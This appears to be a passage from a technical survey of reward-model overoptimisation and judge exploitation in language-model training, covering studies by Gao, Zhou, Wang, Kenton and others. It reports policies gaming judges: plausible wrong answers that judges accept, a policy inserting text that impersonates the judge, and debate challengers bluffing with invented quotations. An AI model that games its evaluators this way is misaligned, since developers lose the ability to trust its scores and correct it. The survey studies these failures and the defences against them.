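If a policy already implies a judge, it isn't obvious why anyone should train another one on the same data. Swamy and colleagues raise this question and propose an answer.

1. A judge fitted to a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.
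2. Sampling new responses from the policy adds no human judgments, because the scores for those responses come from the same judge.
3. If the judge and the policy can represent the same scoring functions, and training finds the exact optimum, both routes lead to the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove this under some further technical assumptions.
4. On many tasks, however, a rule for recognising a good output is simpler than a procedure for producing one. This difference is the *generation–verification gap*.
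5. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough for a good judge but not for a good policy.
6. Reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that does well under the simple judge, which is a smaller search than one over all policies.

The first two steps apply only when the judge has no other source of information. Bhattarai and colleagues' judge adds information because it reads a passage that the policy never receives. A judge built on a stronger pretrained model might also add information.

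The argument depends mostly on the fourth and fifth steps, which may seem odd when the judge and policy have the same architecture and size. The reason is that a reward model assesses a finished summary, while a policy has to choose the third word before the rest exists. The probability it gives that word therefore has to reflect every way the summary could continue. The judge implied by DPO is a sum of these word-by-word quantities, which makes it a more complicated function to learn.

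To test the idea, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The judge and the policy started from the same model and used the same comparisons, and all training used DPO. In the direct version, the policy learned from the human comparisons. In the version with a judge, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the judge ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest and lowest. GPT-4o then assessed the results.

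The version with a judge won by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the team used all the human comparisons or only a fraction of them. The judge also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human data. A second pass of ordinary DPO didn't close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of judge-scored prompts barely helped, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come simply from having more samples.

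The experiments also support the claim that judging summaries is relatively easy. A judge much smaller than the policy picked the best of n summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger judge did no better. The separate judge predicted held-out human choices more accurately than the judge implied by DPO.

Swamy and colleagues then tried two tasks where judging should be about as hard as generating. The first was writing two-word summaries, which leaves little to plan. The second was writing summaries that were scored by how many words they shared, in order, with a human-written reference. A judge would practically have to memorise the references to compute that score, and a policy that had memorised them could copy them out. The separate judge improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point on the first task and didn't help on the second.

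These results fit the explanation well, but they come from small models and variations on one task. Shortening the summaries to two words also changed the training data and left less room for any method to improve. The theory also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough comparisons. The gap showed no sign of narrowing. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the dataset still being too small, so the prediction remains untested.

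### Is judging easier because generating is hard?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implied judges often rank responses less accurately, but dispute a common explanation, that an implied judge has to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They attribute this explanation to other papers and cite Swamy and colleagues only for the observed difference in accuracy, but their results are relevant to both.

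A model's implied judge can provably separate right answers from wrong ones while the model's probability of generating a right answer rises by no more than a constant factor. If the factor is 3 and the model starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of generating a right answer, its implied judge can become perfect while that chance rises to at most three in a billion.

One test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. A one-billion-parameter model trained as an implied judge ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate judge, but it generated no correct routes.

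Razin and colleagues argue that implied judges do worse than separate ones because they depend too much on the exact words in a response. In one experiment, they trained both kinds on responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, then reworded the responses. The separate judge still ranked every pair correctly, while the implied judge ranked about 2% correctly. This can happen because raising the probability of one phrase can lower that of another with the same meaning. When the subject changed, for instance from general chat to mathematics or code, the implied judge did as well as the separate judge or better.

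This weakens the claim that an implied judge is less accurate because it must learn to generate well, but there is still a case for a second stage of training. In the Hamiltonian test, training on comparisons produced a nearly perfect judge but a useless generator, so the developer would still need a way to use the judge to improve the generator's outputs.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that the choice between training against a separate judge and using DPO depends on whether the judge or the policy is more limited. With unlimited data, both methods reach the optimum if the judge can represent the true score and the policy can represent the best response distribution. A separate judge does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is too limited, and DPO does at least as well if only the judge is. If both are too limited,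 either method can do better.

When data is limited, training a separate judge can help if people's preferences depend on only a few features of a response. Shi and colleagues prove this for an artificial task with two-token outputs. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the error bound for the judge is about 14 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants. That result requires a slow search for the relevant features. A faster method has a weaker guarantee, which is no better than DPO's on large datasets. In their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, the separate judge learned more from less data.

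Taken together, these studies give developers a practical reason to train a separate judge: it often ranks responses more accurately. They don't settle why.

### When plausible answers pass

Judging may also be easy because the judge is only recognising answers that look right, which takes less work than establishing that they are right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the difference using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

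The same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the answers and judged them, an arrangement related to self-rewarding training. As judge, it received the question, the proposed answer and the accompanying reasoning, but no reference answer. DPO then trained the policy to prefer answers the judge had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used an answer key only to measure accuracy.

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by turning off its extended reasoning and requiring a short structured reply. On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% over training, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

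The acceptance rate $p$ has two parts, one from correct answers and one from wrong answers:

$$p=a\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-a)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $a$ is the policy's accuracy, TPR is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Since 21% of answers were correct, correct answers contributed 20 percentage points to the overall acceptance rate and wrong ones 52, for a total of 72%. After training, the false-positive rate was 91% in the run that Zhou reports in most detail, and wrong answers alone contributed about 72 points.

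The formula also means that the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, which is 80 percentage points at 20% accuracy and 16 at 84%. This limit follows from arithmetic, so an experiment can only show how close a judge comes to it. When Zhou let the model reason normally, it got 76% to 88% of answers right before training, and after training the acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by 9 to 13 points.

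Because one model filled both roles, training might have made the judge more lenient. To check, Zhou scored the new answers with the original, frozen judge, and its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89% on a sample of 128 questions. Only the answers had changed, so the increase was judge exploitation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

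Other judges accepted many of the same errors, although the policy had never trained against them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

A judge's preference for its own outputs can't explain this by itself, since Llama and Gemma come from different developers. Zhou proposes that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training moves the policy towards more plausible mistakes, so every judge becomes more likely to accept them. After training, all three judges accepted the same 55% of the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, that figure would have been about 47%. The difference shows that their errors are correlated, but not that plausibility is the cause. The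 judges might instead miss the same arithmetic mistakes because they learned from similar text.

Rewarding only the answers that all three judges accepted raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then changed how the judge reached its verdict. Telling the judge to solve the problem before scoring, and to reject the answer if unsure, left the false-positive rate at 0.719. In the *answer-first* version, the judge had to write down its own answer before judging, and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

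A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge committing to an answer before making the comparison. But the acceptance rule also changed, from a score above a threshold to an exact match. The standard judge's reply format also put the score before the explanation and allowed only 256 tokens, which may have left it little room to solve the problem first, as instructed. The test used 128 questions with about 90 wrong answers, so a rate of 0.012 is about one accepted error.

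A larger test supports the result. When the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the policy's answers, it accepted about 1% of the wrong ones and 97% of the correct ones. When Zhou used this version of the judge as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in three runs. The new reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly the same.

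The method works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on 120 programming problems, with 16 attempts at each from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When that model also selected the best attempt, its acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 59 percentage points. Making the model commit to its own solution before judging raised the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same change cut the gap from 38 points to 23.

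The main results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics, and the largest gap depends on suppressing the policy's reasoning. That suppression also makes the remedy look unusually strong, since the same Qwen model solved about 20% of the problems as the policy and 93% as the judge. Even under these conditions, the policy doesn't always exploit the judge. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose without any increase in accuracy in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

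Exact matching also requires a short final answer. Two good summaries of the same article can share almost no sentences, so a judge can't reject a summary just because it differs from the judge's own. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests instead, but has not tried either.

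## Optimising a policy against a fixed judge

In the basic setup, the judge's weights stay frozen while the policy trains, so the judge's mistakes persist throughout training. Training rewards any output that scores well, including those that do so only because the judge overrates them.

### Why high scores contain errors

Suppose that a judge's score is an output's true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow a normal distribution. The highest-scoring outputs will tend to be good, but they will also tend to be the ones where the error happened to be favourable. For an output with score $s$, the expected quality $q$ is

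$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\bar q+(s-\bar s)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where $e$ is the error and the bars mark averages. If the error varies as much as the quality does, an output that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. The other point is error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as the mildest case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In this case, more selection always improves quality, but by less than the score suggests, as in the *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulation.

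For quality to fall, the judge's errors have to depend on the kind of output. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the judge's training data, the judge learns to reward length, even where extra text no longer helps. A policy that keeps lengthening its answers reaches lengths for which the judge has no training data, and the scores there mean little. They had seen policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

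### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

Researchers need to measure quality at many points during optimisation to see it rise and then fall, and human ratings are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against a small judge, whose output is the proxy score, and tracked the gold score alongside it.

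One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter judge, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on a single prompt are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

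Gao and colleagues plot these averages against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. If the generator's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, raising all of them by $m$ produces a KL divergence of $m^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. A divergence of $K$ nats therefore allows a gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and no other change with the same divergence gives a larger gain. This would explain the square-root growth that Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account left unexplained, at least where scores are roughly normal.

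The gold score follows this growth at first and then bends away from it. The fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient α measures how quickly the gold score rises, and β measures how strongly its curve bends down. Both depend on the judge and differ between the two methods. The starting policy has a gold score of 0 by definition. The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. The curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

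Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha-2\beta d=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its peak gold score of 1 at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 draws. By d = 4, or 16 nats, the gain has fallen to zero. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, also invented, reinforcement learning reaches its peak gold score of 1.48 at d = e², about 7.4, which is 55 nats.

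| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 55 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 | out of reach | 0.00 |

As with the invented coefficients, reinforcement learning in the experiments used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. The methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

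### What changes the peak

Optimising against larger judges produced higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the judge's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant while β shrank as the judge grew.

Policy size mattered less than expected, though the comparison covered only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. Against the same judge, a 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but gained less. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

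With a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no higher gold score, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If the result holds, the penalty helps only when a developer sets it to stop the policy near the peak gold score, which the developer can't locate without a gold score to measure.

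More comparisons also helped, but the team found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data made no difference, while four times as much new data clearly did.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a candidate formula. They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality and ask how much gain M comparisons can support. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Together with the limit from the KL budget K, this gives

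$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget worth spending therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. The theory gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't describe how the gold score falls past the peak. It also treats responses as unrelated, so it leaves out most of a neural judge's generalisation between similar responses.

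Both studies measure only the gap between a judge and the model that labelled its data. Real RLHF also has a gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues name the omission of this second gap as the main limitation of their design.

### Errors that a KL penalty can't contain

The square-root limit depends on very high scores being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show what can happen when they aren't. A distribution of scores is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

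$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for all }t>0$$

Suppose the generator produces an output with a score of 1,000 once in a million samples. A policy that produces it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the generator, raises its average score by 10 with a KL divergence from the generator of about 0.08 nats. If an output with a score of 1,000,000 has a probability of one in a trillion, producing it once in 100,000 samples also adds 10 to the average, but with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Further out in the tail, the same gain requires almost no divergence.

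With a light tail, the KL divergence doesn't vanish. If the probability of a score of $x$ were $e^{-x}$, raising the probability of a score of 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy score as the sum of true quality and error. They prove that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the generator, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, the extreme scores come from error, and in the limit such a policy is no better than the generator. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The earlier formula for the optimal policy also fails when the proxy score is heavy-tailed, because the sum $Z(x)$ is infinite at every β and the penalised objective has no maximum.

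The language-model version of the theorem assumes that each token simply extends the text and that the score depends only on the finished response, as in ordinary RLHF. It doesn't require the error to be independent of quality, but the corresponding reassuring result does. Under that result, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's quality grow without bound if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, the proxy score is continuous, and quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

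The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalised run would more likely move far from the generator, in which case quality might improve. They see more danger in setups that cap the KL divergence, or that hold it at a target by adjusting the penalty, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on text written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and the evidence from random tokens was ambiguous for one of the models. They then searched for adversarial token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and add about 0.02 to the average score. This suggests that these judges are light-tailed on the outputs that matter.

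This problem can't arise when the judge's scores are bounded. If a judge returns a number between 0 and 1, as the rubric-based judge described earlier does, a tiny change in how often the policy produces an output can't change the average score much. Such a judge can still accept many wrong answers.

### Exploitation with no initial gain

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies against frozen judges that return a bounded score. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions to GSM8K problems. Wang paired these with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 12 pairings. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and output "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first. The reward was the judge's calibrated confidence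 in "Yes". Wang trained with GRPO and no KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps, and repeated each pairing two to four times.

The judges' acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but the largest average gain in accuracy on 200 held-out problems at any point in training was 0.037, roughly one standard error. Under the weaker judges, accuracy collapsed. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, whereas in Wang's experiments the policies mostly exploited errors that the judges had from the start.

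The accepted mistakes were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic error. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge scored this solution 0.82.

Wang measured how well each judge told right from wrong before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The depth of exploitation is the rise in the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) by steps 101 to 150, divided by the largest possible rise. If a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later, the depth is (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.37.

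| Judge | Policy | AUC | False-positive rate, before → after | Depth | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
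| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.61 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.54 → 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.61 → 0.43 |

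Exploitation was shallower for judges that discriminated better. The rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family the larger judge did better, but size predicted performance poorly across families. Against the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

Accuracy might have stayed flat because the training recipe was too weak, so Wang ran a control using the same recipe with true correctness as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 0.054, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.096, so the judge prevented that policy from improving. The smaller policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat accuracy may be due as much to the recipe as to the judge. The control had only two runs per policy.

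Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang checked four of these 11 by comparing random samples with greedy answers, which use the most probable token at every step. In the two main pairings, the accuracy of random samples rose by 0.13 and 0.23, while greedy accuracy barely changed. The policies had mostly just become more likely to give the answers that were already their most probable, which a developer who watched only training accuracy could have mistaken for learning.

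### Does the capability gap matter?

Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test whether the speed of exploitation depends on the gap in capability between the judge and the policy, or on the judge's own discrimination, whatever policy it faces. Both contradict the gap explanation, which predicts that a judge far ahead of its policy should take longer to exploit. In the first comparison, the pairing with the larger gap (the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy) reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the pairing with the smaller gap (the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy) took about 90.

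Across all 12 pairings, however, the data couldn't distinguish between the two explanations for either speed or depth. Wang defines the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the gap and the AUC nearly always move together. The correlation with depth was −0.30 for the gap and −0.69 for AUC, and the interval for the difference between them just reached zero.

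The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, which is the situation people would face when supervising a very capable system. Only one judge was smaller than the policy it scored, and it was hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems against the policy's 61%. It also came from a different model family.

Wang fixed each stage's specification before running it and reports the deviations, but chose some measures after seeing earlier results. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the manuscript under the direction of Wang, who checked the figures and numbers. The results come from one task and one prompt, with small policies and judges that couldn't reason before answering.

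### Which false positives grow

Two judges with the same false-positive rate can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which wrong answers they accept. At the optimum of the penalised objective, answers with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the generator. If a checker accepts both the right answer and a wrong one, the wrong one's share of the accepted answers should therefore stay the same. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that in real training this share rises in some cases and falls in others, because one set of weights handles every prompt.

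One experiment trained a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, with only 100 possible answers so that every probability could be calculated exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same planted answer while keeping the false-positive rate fixed.

An update for one problem also changes the model's answers to others. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on some problems and rejects it on others, training raises the answer's probability where it is accepted, but the rejections score below average and lower its probability on all of these problems. Roughly, the answer becomes more likely overall when the checker accepts it at a higher rate than the policy's answers in general. For example, if the checker accepts the answer 70% of the time the policy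 gives it, training makes it more likely when the policy's overall pass rate is 50%, but less likely once that rate reaches 90%.

Planted wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers at the start. When each problem had its own planted answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 16.0% at the end, though it varied widely between runs. Under GRPO, the share fell by about 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by about 66 in the second. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an answer no longer affected the result.

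The base model's errors determine how a wrong answer's probability is initially spread across problems. To control for this, the team used one frozen base model that spread the probability almost evenly over all the problems, and changed only the problems on which the answer was accepted. Training suppressed the answer even when it was accepted on half of the problems.

This affects which errors a developer should fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the checker that removed equally many false positives. One stopped the checker from accepting a wrong answer shared by all problems, and the other stopped it from accepting wrong answers specific to single problems. The first repair left the policy 8 percentage points more accurate at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at a higher one. The policy's average score from the checker was always 0.973 or above, so a developer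 could not have seen the difference from the training reward. A strong KL penalty held the policy to the base model's mix of right and wrong answers. This cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% where training would otherwise have suppressed the wrong answers.

The direction of the effect also depended on the learning rate, and the rule about pass rates accounts for only one of several influences of similar size. The team planted the errors and used a checker instead of a learned judge. They offer the mechanism as a hypothesis for language models, where a shared error would more likely be a persuasive habit than an identical string.

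### Combining several judges

An *ensemble* scores each output with several judges, in the hope that they won't all overrate the same output. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) trained five judges on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

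Suppose the five judges score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a second answer 1.8. The first answer has the higher average, 2 to 1.8, because of a single outlier. Ranking by the lowest score instead puts the second answer ahead, 1.8 to 1. A variance penalty with weight 0.5 also puts the second answer ahead. The first answer's variance is 4, so its score drops from 2 to 0, while the second stays at 1.8.

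Their experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and included a version in which 25% of the labels were wrong. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, neither cautious method overoptimised, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. For PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single judge, eliminating it took a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

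An ensemble of judges can't detect an error that all its members share, and judges trained on the same comparisons share many errors. Even judges from different developers can share them, and in Zhou's experiment the policy learned to exploit three such judges at once.

### Staying where the judge has data

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the generator, but a judge is accurate near its own training data, which may not be close to the generator. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly restricts the policy to the region near the judge's data. It trains the judge both to score the responses in that data and to predict their next tokens. A token counts as unsupported if the judge's data wouldn't contain it at that point.

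During reinforcement learning, the critic assigns every unsupported token the lowest possible value, however the judge would have scored the finished response. The policy learns to avoid those tokens. Once it uses only supported tokens, the critic's estimates for them are the same as in ordinary training, so the method doesn't penalise a policy simply for moving away from the generator. Dai and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the policy improves steadily until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

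They tested the premise by measuring how often the judge agreed with a gold model about whether a new response was better than the initial model's. It agreed 75.9% of the time for supported responses and 58.1% for unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Unsupported responses became more common as ordinary training went on. The method avoided overoptimisation better than the alternatives in their experiments.

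The judge was still wrong about a quarter of the supported responses, and the method does not correct those errors. An ordinary-looking solution with one arithmetic error, like those in Wang's experiment, would probably count as supported. The method also excludes any good response that the judge's data doesn't cover. Because language models give almost every token some probability, a developer has to choose a cutoff below which a token counts as unsupported.

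### Debate before the judge

In debate, a second player argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, was much larger than those in the other studies, and the frozen judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The same policy played both the solver and the challenger under different prompts. The judge voted eight times, and each player's reward was the share of votes in its favour.

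Without a challenger, the policy learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or commented on its verdict. About 90% of its outputs contained such text by 30% of the way through training. The reward rose while accuracy and the judge's agreement with the answer key fell. With a challenger, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a challenger, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when training on true correctness, so adding a challenger closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last of these. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

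Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The policy then exploited the judge sooner, with or without debate. Letting the solver reply to the challenge recovered much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to that of the normal judge with a single challenge.

Debate only worked once the team limited the challenger to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the challenger wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But the limit also keeps the challenger from explaining subtle errors properly. Against the weakened judge, challengers invented quotations and bluffed, and the judge often accepted their claims.

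Debate also took longer and needed more compute to train, because the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter and spend half of each batch on the challenger. Mathematics problems have a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones on tasks without one, and those are the tasks for which developers most need a learned judge.

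## Molecule and image generators trained against learned scores

Molecules and images have no answer key, but a chemist can make a molecule and measure its effect, and anyone can count the animals in a picture. Both checks are too slow for the many thousands of samples that training needs, so developers train against an automatic score, often from a learned judge.

### REINVENT

*Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues, 2017) describes REINVENT, a system that designs molecules as text in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's atoms, rings and branches as a line of characters. A recurrent neural network learned to predict the next character in a string by training on 1.5 million structures from ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their biological activity. About 94% of the strings it generated were valid molecules, and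 90% of those were new.

Olivecrona and colleagues call this network, the generator, the *prior*. The policy, which they call the *agent*, starts as a copy of it. The evaluator is a scoring function $S$ that rates each finished molecule from −1 to 1 and, unlike an adversarially trained discriminator, stays fixed throughout training.

For each molecule $A$ that the agent generates, training moves the agent's log-probability towards a target:

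$$\log P_{\text{target}}(A)=\log P_{\text{prior}}(A)+\sigma S(A)$$

The loss is the squared difference between the two. The target, once normalised to sum to one, is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/σ.

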